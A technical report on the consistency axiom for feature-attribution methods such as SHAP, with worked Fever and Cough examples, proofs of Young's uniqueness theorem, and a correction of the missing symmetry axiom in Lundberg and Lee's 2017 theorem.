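# Consistency guarantees for feature-attribution methods: exact, infinite-sample and absent guarantees, and why inconsistency is hard to test

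## What the consistency axiom says and how methods are graded by it

A feature-attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each input feature a number that measures how much it contributed to the prediction. For a model that scores loan applications, the method might attribute a 12-point increase in the score to an applicant's income and a 30-point decrease to a missed payment. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often disagree. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

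One way to evaluate feature-attribution methods is to write down properties that any reasonable method should have, then prove which methods have them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, stated one such property, consistency, as part of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework that borrows its central idea from game theory. Loosely, consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, that feature's attribution should not go down. This requirement is hard to object to, but it is also hard to check for a particular method because it covers every possible pair of models.

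### Subsets, value functions and Shapley values

To define what a feature contributes, we have to decide what the model would output without it, since most models cannot run with half their inputs missing. The usual way to do this is with a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the features, equal to the model's output when only the features in S are treated as known. With M features there are 2^M subsets, from the empty set to the full set N, and v(N) is the model's prediction.

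There are several ways to deal with the unknown features. Here f is the model, x is the input to explain, and x_S is the part of x that S covers.

- The conditional value function averages the model's output over inputs that match x on the known features: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
- The marginal value function keeps the known features at their values in x and draws the unknown ones from background data, ignoring any correlation with the known ones: $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
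- The single-baseline value function takes the unknown features from one fixed reference input x′: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$.

Terminology varies between papers. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat these as separate attribution methods, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) uses "interventional" for what this report calls the marginal version. The conditional and marginal versions agree when the features are independent, but generally give different attributions for the same prediction when the features are correlated. A claim that a method is consistent is therefore incomplete unless the value function is specified.

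Given v, the marginal contribution of feature i to a subset S that lacks it is the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). A feature has one marginal contribution for every subset of the others, which makes 2^(M−1) of them, and they can differ a great deal. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for splitting a joint payoff among players, boils them down to one number:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

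If the features are added one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S are added before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in v when i is added, taken over all orders. SHAP values are Shapley values of a value function built from the model's expected output. Lundberg and Lee defined them with the conditional expectation and then, for practical computation, offered the marginal expectation as an approximation that assumes independent features. The term "SHAP value" alone therefore does not specify which value function was used.

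Consistency is often discussed alongside two other properties, local accuracy and symmetry. Local accuracy means that the attributions and a base value, usually v(∅), add up to the model's output. Shapley values have this property because, whatever order the features are added in, the changes in v sum to v(N) − v(∅). Symmetry means that relabelling the features relabels the attributions in the same way, so two interchangeable features get equal credit.

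### The axiom

Take two models f and f′, the same input x, and value functions v and v′ that follow the same recipe. A method that assigns attribution φ_i to feature i is consistent if the following holds for every such pair and every feature:

$$\text{if } v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \text{ for all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}, \text{ then } \phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x).$$

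Under the consistency axiom, if none of a feature's marginal contributions fall from one model to another, its attribution must not fall either. A method violates the axiom only if the attribution falls when none of the marginal contributions do. A drop in attribution is therefore not evidence of inconsistency until someone has established that none of the marginal contributions fell.

Game theorists had the same condition decades earlier. Young (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions of Cooperative Games*, called it monotonicity, and later writers often call it strong monotonicity to distinguish it from weaker conditions. Players take the place of features, and any two games with the same players take the place of the two models.

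The inequalities are weak, and f and f′ can be swapped. So if a feature's marginal contributions are identical in the two models, the axiom applies in both directions and the feature's attribution must be identical too. If some of its marginal contributions rise and others fall, the axiom does not constrain its attribution.

### Fever and Cough

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the axiom with two tiny decision trees. Each takes two yes/no features, Fever and Cough, and outputs a score. The four combinations are equally common, so the features are independent and each is present half the time.

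Model A outputs 80 if both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 to Model A's output whenever Cough is present, so it outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for Cough alone, and 0 otherwise. The prediction to explain is for a patient with both symptoms.

The features here are independent, so the conditional and marginal value functions are equal, and each entry of v is a plain average. For example, half the patients with a fever also have a cough, so v(Fever) in model A is the average of 80 and 0.

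| Known features | v in model A | v in model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Fever and Cough | 80 | 90 |

With two features, the premise for Cough consists of two inequalities. When added first, Cough contributes 40 − 20 = 20 in model A and 50 − 25 = 25 in model B. When added after Fever, it contributes 80 − 40 = 40 in A and 90 − 45 = 45 in B. Neither contribution is smaller in B, so the premise holds and a consistent method must not give Cough less credit in B than in A. The Shapley value averages the two contributions with equal weight, because Cough comes first in half the orders, and so rises from 30 in A to 35 in B.

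Fever's marginal contributions are 20 and 40 in model A. They are the same in model B (45 − 25 = 20 and 90 − 50 = 40), so its Shapley value stays at 30. In both models, the Shapley values add up to the change in output, as local accuracy requires: 30 + 30 = 80 − 20 in model A, and 35 + 30 = 90 − 25 in model B.

A different value function gives different numbers. With a single baseline patient who has neither symptom, v for model A is 0, 0, 0 and 80, in the same row order, and each symptom gets 40. For model B, v is 0, 0, 10 and 90. Cough contributes 10 on its own and 90 when added to Fever, so it gets the average, 50, while Fever stays at 40. Cough's attribution still rises from model A to model B and Fever's still doesn't change, but comparing a 35 from one value function with a 40 from another would not tell a reader anything about the models.

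Lundberg, Erion and Lee chose this pair of models to show that the axiom is needed, even though it may seem obvious. Scores that follow only a tree's own decision path, which were common in practice at the time, give Cough less credit in model B than in model A.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A year later, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presented TreeExplainer, an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees, and compared it with other methods on 21 metrics. To measure local accuracy, the team ran each method on 100 samples, computed how far the attributions were from the model's output, and converted the error into a score between 0 and 1. They graded consistency, another of the 21 metrics, by each method's theoretical guarantees instead of measuring it, explaining that a computational test would have to enumerate a search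 space that grows exponentially with the number of features.

The paper names its three categories in a single sentence. Spelled out, they come to this:

- **Exact guarantee.** Consistency holds for every pair of models at every run, for a stated value function.
- **Infinite-sample guarantee.** The method's estimates converge to consistent values as the number of samples grows, but a finite run may violate the axiom.
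- **No guarantee.** No theorem ensures consistency, whether or not anyone has exhibited a violation.

TreeExplainer has an exact guarantee because it computes Shapley values without sampling. Methods that estimate Shapley values for arbitrary models usually sample subsets or orders of features, because the full sum has too many terms to compute. The strongest guarantee these sampling methods can have is the infinite-sample one.

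A method that samples a finite number of feature orders can violate the axiom. Suppose it estimates Cough's Shapley value from one random order per model. In model A it reports 20 if Cough comes before Fever and 40 if Cough comes after. In model B it reports 25 or 45. One time in four, it will draw Cough second for A and first for B, so Cough's attribution will appear to drop from 40 to 25. That run violates the axiom because Cough contributes more in B than in A in either position. With more orders, the estimates approach 30 and 35 and the error becomes rarer.

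"No guarantee" is the loosest category because it includes both methods with a published counterexample and methods that nobody has analysed. A new theorem could move an unanalysed method to a higher category even though the method itself hasn't changed. The scale grades what people have proved about a method, which is related to but distinct from how the method behaves on real models. A method without a guarantee might never violate the axiom on any pair of models its users care about.

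### Comparing two versions of a model

The consistency axiom compares two models, but most people who run an attribution method have only one. Lundberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that consistency matters to these people too, because under an inconsistent method a feature with a large attribution may be less important than one with a small attribution. The argument is sound, but it also requires symmetry. Suppose replacing feature j with feature i never lowers v, whichever other features are known. In a second model where i and j trade roles, every marginal contribution of i is no larger than in the original, so by consistency its attribution is no larger either. By symmetry, i's attribution in the second model equals j's in the original, so in the original i gets at least as much credit as j. In model B, v(Cough) is 50 and v(Fever) is 45, so Cough must get at least as much credit as Fever.

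The axiom applies directly when models are updated. Young thought monotonicity supported using the Shapley value where "the underlying 'game' is changing", for example in cost allocation. In a machine-learning counterpart, the update audit, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) subtract a model's old attributions from its new ones and read the difference as a shift in what the model relies on. Their paper, *Delta-Audit*, covers 45 updates across five families of classical models and three small datasets. Changing the search routine in a nearest-neighbour classifier left the top ten features the same on every dataset. Making a gradient-boosting model's trees deeper on the breast-cancer data redistributed credit more than any other update.

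If a method is consistent and a feature's attribution falls between two versions of a model, an auditor can conclude that at least one of the feature's marginal contributions fell, because the axiom rules out a drop otherwise. Likewise, a rise in attribution means that at least one of them rose. Neither inference shows which marginal contribution changed or by how much. If the method isn't consistent, the auditor can't draw either conclusion, and the attribution may have dropped even though every marginal contribution rose.

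Hemmat and Fatemi's own scores satisfy consistency. They use occlusion, which sets one feature to a baseline value and records how far the output drops. With a single-baseline value function, that drop is the feature's marginal contribution when added to all the other features. This is one of the marginal contributions in the axiom's premise, so it cannot fall if none of them does. However, occlusion does not satisfy local accuracy, as the paper acknowledges.

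The inference also depends on holding the background data fixed. Suppose model A stays the same but fever becomes more common, affecting three patients in four. For a patient with both symptoms, v becomes 30 with nothing known, 40 with Fever, 60 with Cough and 80 with both. Cough's contributions are now 30 and 40, so its Shapley value is 35, the same as for model B. Someone who sees Cough's value rise from 30 to 35 cannot tell from this change alone whether the model or the patient population changed. Hemmat and Fatemi guard against this by using the same baseline for both versions.

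People sometimes ask more of the axiom than it can deliver. *VeriX-Anon* (2026), a framework for checking outsourced data anonymization, uses exact TreeExplainer values as a fingerprint of a dataset. Its authors cite local accuracy and consistency as the reason why a change in the data's predictive structure will show up in the attributions "rather than as sampling noise". The freedom from noise is real, but it comes from exact computation. And consistency does not ensure that a change will be visible. Take a third model that outputs 80 for both symptoms, 30 for a cough alone, 10 for a fever alone and 0 for neither. Compared with model A, Cough's marginal contributions move from 20 and 40 to 25 and 35. One rose and one fell, the axiom has no bearing, and Cough's Shapley value stays at exactly 30. (Fever's drops to 20, so the full list of attributions would give this particular change away.)

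### Other things called consistency

The word has at least four other uses close by, and some of them attach to the same methods.

In statistics, an estimator is consistent if it converges to the quantity it estimates as the sample grows. This property is close enough to the infinite-sample guarantee to be confused with it. A sampling method that is a consistent estimator of the Shapley value in this sense satisfies the axiom in the limit because the Shapley value does. But a method can also converge to a quantity that violates the axiom, and then more samples won't fix the violation.

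People also use "consistent" to mean agreement, either between runs or between methods. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures agreement between runs. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled subsets, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, both return different numbers when re-run on the same input. The study measured this variation before attributing any change in the explanations to the binning of continuous features, and in some LIME conditions the change was no larger than the run-to-run variation. Agreement between methods is often poor. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and co-workers in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction, over six methods and four tasks, was below 0.5. Neither kind of agreement shows whether a method satisfies the axiom. A deterministic method can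 be inconsistent even though it returns the same numbers on every run, and two methods that both satisfy the axiom can disagree because their value functions differ.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define consistency in another way: inputs that receive the same explanation should receive the same predicted label. They measure the probability that this happens for one fixed model and a given distribution of inputs. They prove that SHAP scores perfectly and LIME does not, but this does not confirm the consistency axiom, because the proof relies on local accuracy. If two inputs have the same attributions and the base value is constant, the attributions sum to the same output, so the labels match. Any method with local accuracy and a constant base value would also score perfectly, including the path-based tree scores that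 get Cough wrong.

The confusion matters in practice because Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, has a metric called Consistency that implements this definition. It sorts a batch of attributions into discrete groups and reports how often inputs in the same group share a predicted class. The metric uses only one model, so a perfect score is no evidence about whether a method satisfies the SHAP axiom.

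The remaining use comes from game theory, where "consistency" usually refers to reduced games. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, introduced the version used for the Shapley value. Some players leave with what the rule awards them, and those who remain play a smaller game in which each group's worth is what is left over after the departed players receive their awards. The rule is consistent if the remaining players get the same amounts as before. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, restates the related result that the Shapley value is the only rule that is consistent in this sense and also splits the surplus equally in two-player games. Models A and B are two-player games, so the second condition is easy to check. In model B, Cough alone adds 25 and Fever alone adds 20, the two together add 65, and half of the remaining 20 brings them to 35 and 30. Casajus,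 Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, extend the property to games where a group's worth depends on how the outsiders organise themselves. Reduced-game consistency relates a game to games with fewer players, whereas the SHAP axiom relates two games with the same players. The two are easy to confuse because both help to single out the Shapley value, but a proof of one is not a proof of the other.

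## Proofs: which attribution rules are consistent, and when only the Shapley value is left

For the Shapley value, the proof of consistency takes one line. Let $w_S$ be the weight that the Shapley formula gives to subset S, $\Delta_S$ feature i's marginal contribution to S in the first model, and $\Delta'_S$ its marginal contribution to S in the second. The two attributions then differ by

$$\phi_i(f', x) - \phi_i(f, x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S\,(\Delta'_S - \Delta_S).$$

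The axiom's premise makes every bracketed term zero or positive, and the weights are positive, so the attribution cannot fall. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) rightly presents this as a trivial consequence of the formula. The argument also proves slightly more than the axiom requires. Because no Shapley weight is zero, the Shapley value must rise if at least one marginal contribution rises and none falls.

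The proof requires only that the weights in the Shapley value be non-negative and the same for both models. It doesn't use the factorials or the fact that the weights add up to one. Any other rule that adds up marginal contributions with fixed non-negative weights is therefore consistent too.

### The non-negative-weights criterion

Among linear rules, these weighted sums are the only consistent ones. A rule is linear if adding two value functions adds their attributions, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies the attributions by the same constant. A linear rule is consistent exactly when, for every feature i, it has the form

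$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w^i_S\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad w^i_S \ge 0.$$

The weights can differ from feature to feature and can depend on the input x, but they must not depend on the model.

We have already seen that such a rule is consistent. For the converse, take a rule that is linear and consistent, and let d = v′ − v be the difference between two value functions. By linearity, feature i's attribution changes by φ_i(d), so consistency means that φ_i(d) is non-negative whenever all of i's marginal contributions in d are non-negative. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, if a linear quantity is non-negative whenever all the linear quantities on some finite list are non-negative, then it is a sum of the quantities on the list with non-negative weights. Here the list consists of i's marginal contributions, so φ_i has the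 form above.

Suppose a linear rule gives feature i's marginal contribution to one subset S a weight of −0.1. If a model is changed so that v rises by 10 on S ∪ {i} and stays the same on every other subset, only that marginal contribution changes. It rises by 10, so i's attribution falls by 1, which violates consistency. The same change produces a violation for any linear rule with a negative weight, provided that some model has the altered value function. With a single baseline that differs from x in every feature, such a model always exists.

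Game theorists call these rules probabilistic values when each feature's weights add up to one. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that they are all linear and give nothing to a null player (one whose marginal contributions are all zero), but that in general they lack local accuracy and symmetry. If a probabilistic value is also symmetric, the weight of a subset depends only on its size.

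Consistent rules don't have to be linear. For example, a rule that credits each feature with its largest marginal contribution is consistent, because the largest of several numbers cannot fall if none of them does. A rule is consistent if and only if each feature's attribution is a non-decreasing function of that feature's own marginal contributions.

### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and fixed-order rules

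Three simple rules meet the criterion without being the Shapley value.

Leave-one-out, the rule behind Hemmat and Fatemi's occlusion scores, credits feature i with v(N) − v(N∖{i}), so it puts all the weight on the subset N∖{i}. In model A, the fever-and-cough model that outputs 80 only when both symptoms are present, leave-one-out gives each symptom 80 − 40 = 40. These credits add up to 80, but the change in output to explain is 60, so local accuracy fails.

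The Banzhaf value is the average of a feature's marginal contributions, with weight 1/2^(M−1) on every subset of the other features. It equals the Shapley value when there are two features. With three or more, the Banzhaf values usually don't add up to the right total.

A fixed-order rule adds the features one at a time in an order chosen in advance and credits each with the change in v when it is added. The changes always sum to v(N) − v(∅), so local accuracy holds. But symmetry fails. If Fever is added first, it gets 20 in model A and Cough gets 40, even though the two symptoms are interchangeable in that model.

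A product of three features separates all these rules. Suppose that v is 1 with all three features known and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Where the weight goes | Attributions | Sum | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | every subset, by size | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | nothing |
| Leave-one-out | all other features known | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | local accuracy |
| Banzhaf | every subset equally | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | local accuracy |
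| Fixed order | the features earlier in the order | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | symmetry |

The proof requires the order to be the same for every model. The path-based tree scores that get Cough wrong also use a single order, but that order comes from each tree's own splits, so their weights change with the model and the proof doesn't apply.

Every linear rule that is both consistent and locally accurate is a weighted average of fixed-order rules. We can draw an arrow from each subset S to each S ∪ {i} and label it with the weight that i's attribution gives to S. When we add up all the attributions, v(T) must cancel for every T between the empty set and the full set, so the weights on the arrows into T must have the same total as the weights on the arrows out of it. The weights therefore form one unit of flow from the empty set to the full set. Any such flow splits into routes that add the features one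 by one. Each route is an order, and the amount of flow along it is that order's weight in the average. Giving all orders equal weight produces the Shapley value. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, prove a decomposition of this kind while reworking part of a 1978 paper by Robert Weber.

The Banzhaf value is the alternative with the most serious advocates. In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) recommend it over the Shapley value for tree ensembles, partly because it is easier to interpret. It is the expected change in v when a feature joins a random subset of the others. They compared the two rules on four datasets. On three, both rules ranked the 20 features with the largest mean absolute attributions in the same order. The rankings differed a little more for individual predictions,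 but on three datasets an average of one swap was enough to make the top ten features match.

Karczmarz and colleagues also prove that the choice of weights sometimes makes no difference to average importance. Their result covers yes/no features, with all combinations equally common, and models in which switching a given feature on never raises the output for some inputs and lowers it for others. Under these conditions, every rule with non-negative weights that add up to one gives a feature the same mean absolute attribution over the data. In Model A, which meets these conditions, leave-one-out gives Fever attributions of size 40, 40, 0 and 0 across the four possible patients, and the Shapley value gives 30, 30, 10 and 10, so both average 20. The individual explanations still differ, so the result supports using the rule that takes less computation for global rankings but is less useful for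 explaining a single prediction.

### Young's theorem

Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value satisfy consistency and symmetry, and a fixed-order rule satisfies consistency and local accuracy. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three properties. Game theorists call local accuracy "efficiency" and consistency "strong monotonicity".

The theorem assumes efficiency, symmetry and consistency. Shapley's original characterisation in 1953 also used efficiency and symmetry, but it needed linearity and the null-player property where this theorem uses consistency. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982), a working paper that preceded the published version, gives a full proof in a few pages. Its main ideas are as follows.

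First, because consistency applies in both directions, a feature's credit depends only on its own marginal contributions.

Next, consider the value function that is zero everywhere. By symmetry all features get the same credit, and by local accuracy the credits sum to zero, so each is zero. If a feature has no effect in some other value function, its marginal contributions there are all zero, the same as they are here, so it also gets zero credit.

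The rest of the proof breaks v into unanimity games. The unanimity game for a set R of features has value 1 if all of R is known and 0 otherwise. After we subtract the constant v(∅), which affects no marginal contribution, every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with positive or negative weights. We use induction on the number of terms in this sum, and assume that the rule agrees with the Shapley value for every sum with fewer terms than v has.

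- If some term's set R leaves out feature i, delete that term. Adding i never changes its value, so i's marginal contributions stay the same and so does its credit. The shorter sum falls under the induction hypothesis, so i gets its Shapley value.
- The remaining features are the ones that belong to every term's set. They are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal credit. Local accuracy fixes how much they get in total, because all the other features already have their Shapley values. The Shapley value splits the same total in the same way.

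Model B, which adds 10 to model A's output whenever Cough is present, illustrates how the induction determines credit without assuming a formula for the rule. After we subtract the base value of 25, its value function has three terms: 20 for Fever alone, 25 for Cough alone and 20 for the pair. To find Fever's credit, we delete the Cough term, leaving 20 for Fever and 20 for the pair. In this smaller game, Cough's credit depends only on the pair term, which the two symptoms split equally, so Cough gets 10. The total is 40, so Fever gets the other 30. Deleting the Cough term doesn't change Fever's marginal contributions, so Fever's credit in model B must also be 30.

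Young works with superadditive games, where merging two disjoint groups never loses value, so every game used in the proof must also be superadditive. The proof in the working paper therefore starts from a fully symmetric game and subtracts unanimity games from it, but the induction is otherwise similar.

Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a different proof that avoids unanimity games. It links the game of interest to a fully symmetric one through a chain of games, keeping one player's marginal contributions fixed at each step. In Pintér's example, three players are worth nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 3, players 1 and 3 are worth 1, players 2 and 3 are worth 2, and all three are worth 3. To find player 2's credit:

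1. Raise the value of players 1 and 3 to 2 and the value of all three to 4. Player 2's marginal contributions do not change, and players 1 and 2 become interchangeable.
2. From there, lower the value of players 1 and 2 to 2 and the value of all three to 3. This leaves player 3's marginal contributions unchanged and makes all three players interchangeable, so each gets 1.
3. Go back one game. Player 3 still gets 1 there, and players 1 and 2 split the remaining 3 equally, so player 2 gets 1.5. Player 2 must get the same amount in the original game.

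Both proofs use consistency only when marginal contributions are equal. So the theorem still holds if we replace consistency with marginality, the weaker requirement that a feature with the same marginal contributions in two models gets the same credit in both. Any locally accurate and symmetric rule that satisfies marginality is the Shapley value, and is therefore consistent.

Marginality is still a strong requirement because it makes a feature's credit depend only on that feature's own marginal contributions. Equal division, which gives every feature the same share of the total, is locally accurate and symmetric but fails marginality. The total rises from 60 in model A to 65 in model B, so Fever's equal share rises from 30 to 32.5 even though none of its marginal contributions has changed.

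Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, study a weaker version, constrained marginality, which fixes a player's credit only if the total value also stays the same. Equal division passes this version, so to single out the Shapley value for three or more players, they have to add the null-player property and the condition that a group's combined credit must not rise if its value falls and nothing else changes. They also show that, for locally accurate rules, constrained marginality is equivalent to preventing a group from raising its combined credit by shifting value among its own members. In their machine-learning example, a pharmaceutical company wants a health model's treatment features to look important. Under the Shapley value, the company can't increase these features' combined credit through feature engineering that only moves explanatory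 value from one treatment feature to another.

Young's theorem also depends on which value functions the rule has to handle. If there were only one model, there would be nothing to compare it with, so equal division would count as consistent. Pintér proves uniqueness for several restricted classes, including monotone games, where adding players never lowers the value, but warns that each class needs its own check. Shapley's 1953 characterisation, for example, works for monotone games but not for strictly monotone ones. Someone who only compares models of a narrow type therefore can't assume that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the axioms for them. The Shapley value is still consistent for those models, because the proof of its consistency works for any two models.

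### The 2017 theorem and the missing axiom

Lundberg and Lee brought Young's theorem into machine learning in 2017. Their version covers additive explanations, which consist of a base value and one number per feature. It requires local accuracy, consistency and what they call missingness, which means that a feature absent from the input, such as a word that does not appear in a text, gets zero. They state in Theorem 1 that only one additive explanation has all three properties, and that its numbers are the Shapley values.

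The theorem as stated is false, because the fixed-order rule satisfies every property on the list but isn't the Shapley value. The list omits symmetry, which the paper describes as a property "that we show to be redundant in this setting", referring to a supplement for the argument.

Sundararajan and Najmi pointed this out with the product of three independent features, each of which equals 1 with a small probability ε. In the input to explain, all three equal 1. The Shapley value gives each feature a third of the credit. Adding the features in a fixed order gives them ε² − ε³, ε − ε² and 1 − ε, so the third feature gets almost all the credit when ε is small. Both rules are consistent, and their attributions add up to the same total.

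Consistency does not imply symmetry, because it compares a feature only with itself in another model and does not relate feature i to feature j. In terms of the criterion above, each feature can have its own set of weights.

van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, works through the details and finds the mistake. The argument for redundancy swaps the two features and then draws a conclusion that only follows if symmetry already holds. The thesis also contains a full proof that a fixed-order rule satisfies the three listed properties, with a two-feature model to show the asymmetry. The model's value is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one and 3 with both. Removing the features in a fixed order gives one of them 2 and the other 1.

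There are smaller problems in the 2017 statement, and these come from missing features:

- The printed formula counts all M features in its weights but sums only over subsets of those present. For an input with two of three features present, van Batenburg constructs a model where the attributions should add up to 2 and the formula gives 1.
- If symmetry also applies to missing features, then no rule can satisfy local accuracy, missingness and symmetry together. Suppose that one of two interchangeable features is missing. Missingness gives it zero, so symmetry gives the other zero too, even when that feature accounts for the whole output.

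Both problems go away if we count only the features present in the input. Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem, that the Shapley value computed over those features is the only rule that satisfies local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency, with symmetry and consistency restricted to the features present. The proof turns each model into a game and applies Young's result. It assumes that hiding different sets of features always produces different inputs, so that every possible game comes from some model.

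Later publications still use the original version of the theorem. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) derives uniqueness from local accuracy, monotonicity and missingness, and lists symmetry as an additional property. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* uses only strong monotonicity and completeness, another name for local accuracy. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey restated the 2017 theorem without symmetry and cited the original paper for the proof.

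The correction, which adds symmetry to the axioms, makes little difference to someone deciding whether to use the Shapley value, because few people would want an explanation that depends on the order in which the features are listed. It matters more for judging other methods. Lundberg and Lee concluded that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, but under the corrected theorem they may violate symmetry instead. Showing that a method differs from the Shapley value is therefore not enough to show that it is inconsistent. We also have to show that it is locally accurate and symmetric, and that the theorem covers the class of models in question. If so, the method must violate consistency for some pair of models, even if nobody has found one.

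### Comparing two features of one model

Symmetry also matters for the most common use of attributions, which is ranking the features of a single model. Say that feature i dominates feature j if

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) \ge v(S \cup \{j\}) \quad \text{for all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i, j\}.$$

In words, knowing i instead of j never gives a lower value. Cough dominates Fever in this way in model B, where we saw that a consistent and symmetric rule gives the dominating feature at least as much credit as the other.

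The argument was to swap i and j, then apply consistency and symmetry. This requires that none of i's marginal contributions be larger after the swap. Let v* be the value function after the swap, and let S be any set containing neither feature. In v*, the marginal contribution of i to S is v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), which is at most v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), its contribution in v. The marginal contribution of i to S ∪ {j} in v* is v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}), which is at most v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}), its contribution in v.

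For the Shapley value we can also compute the gap directly. Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other and collecting terms gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr].$$

The weights are positive and add up to one, so the gap between two Shapley values is a weighted average of the advantage of knowing i instead of j. With two features, there is only one term. In model B, the gap is v(Cough) − v(Fever) = 50 − 45 = 5, which equals the difference between the attributions, 35 for Cough and 30 for Fever.

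Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) argued that we can't compare attributions across features without consistency. This is right as a warning but too strong as a general rule, and consistency alone isn't enough to make attributions comparable. A fixed-order rule is consistent, yet if Cough comes first in model B, it gets 25 and Fever gets 40, even though Cough dominates Fever. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value are both consistent and symmetric, so they always respect dominance, and the proof of this doesn't use local accuracy.

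An inconsistent rule can also rank features well within one model. Suppose an analyst divides the Shapley values by their sum to report percentages. Fever gets 50% in model A and about 46% in model B, although none of its marginal contributions has changed, so the percentages are inconsistent. But as long as the sum is positive, dividing by it doesn't change the order of the features. The analyst can compare two features of model B by their percentages, but shouldn't read the drop from 50% to 46% as a change in what Fever contributes.

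The converse of the dominance result is false, since one feature can have a larger attribution than another without making larger contributions everywhere. A counterexample needs at least three features, because with two the gap between the attributions has only one term. We add a third yes/no feature, Age, for patients over 65, and use a single baseline patient with none of the three. We set v to 10 for Fever alone, 20 for Cough alone, 0 for Age alone, 40 for Fever and Cough, 50 for Fever and Age, 30 for Cough and Age, and 60 for all three.

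| Rule | Fever | Cough | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Banzhaf | 27.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 30 | 10 | 20 |

All three rules rank Fever above Cough, even though Cough contributes 20 and Fever only 10 when nothing else is known. Fever ranks higher because it contributes 20 more than Cough when the patient's age is known.

The rules disagree about Cough and Age. Cough is worth more when nothing else is known (20 against 0), and Age is worth more when Fever is known (50 against 40), so neither dominates the other and the axioms allow either order. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average the two comparisons equally and put Cough first, while leave-one-out uses only the comparison with Fever known and puts Age first. With three features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values always give the same ranking, because the difference between any two features' scores is the same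 under both. With four or more features, they weight the comparisons differently and can produce different rankings.

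## Does consistency of the value function carry over to the model?

The consistency axiom compares two value functions, but people who rely on it usually expect it to apply to models, so that if a model comes to depend more on a feature, the feature's attribution won't fall. Whether the axiom guarantees this depends on how the value function treats unknown features, and with the conditional value function it does not.

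### Two features that are always equal

Suppose that two yes/no features are always equal and that each is 1 half the time. The input to explain is (1, 1). The first model outputs 2x₂, so it ignores feature 1. The second outputs 0.5x₁, so feature 1 is all it uses. Feature 1 then has these marginal contributions and Shapley values:

| Value function | Model | Feature 1 added first | Feature 1 added second | Shapley value |
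|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5x₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 2x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.5x₁ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

Under the marginal value function, feature 1's contributions rise from 0 to 0.25 in both positions, so its attribution rises too. Under the conditional value function, its attribution falls from 0.5 to 0.125, even though the first model doesn't use the feature and the second uses only that feature.

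The axiom allows the attribution to fall because its premise fails for the conditional value function. The features are always equal, so learning that x₁ = 1 also reveals that x₂ = 1. This raises the first model's expected output from 1 to 2, but the second model's only from 0.25 to 0.5. Feature 1's contribution when added first therefore falls from 1 to 0.25.

The consistency axiom constrains whatever rule fills in missing features. This is easy to miss because Lundberg and Lee wrote the axiom in terms of the model f. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) point out in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* that this f takes inputs with missing features. Real models can't do that without such a rule.

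### Which changes to a model carry through

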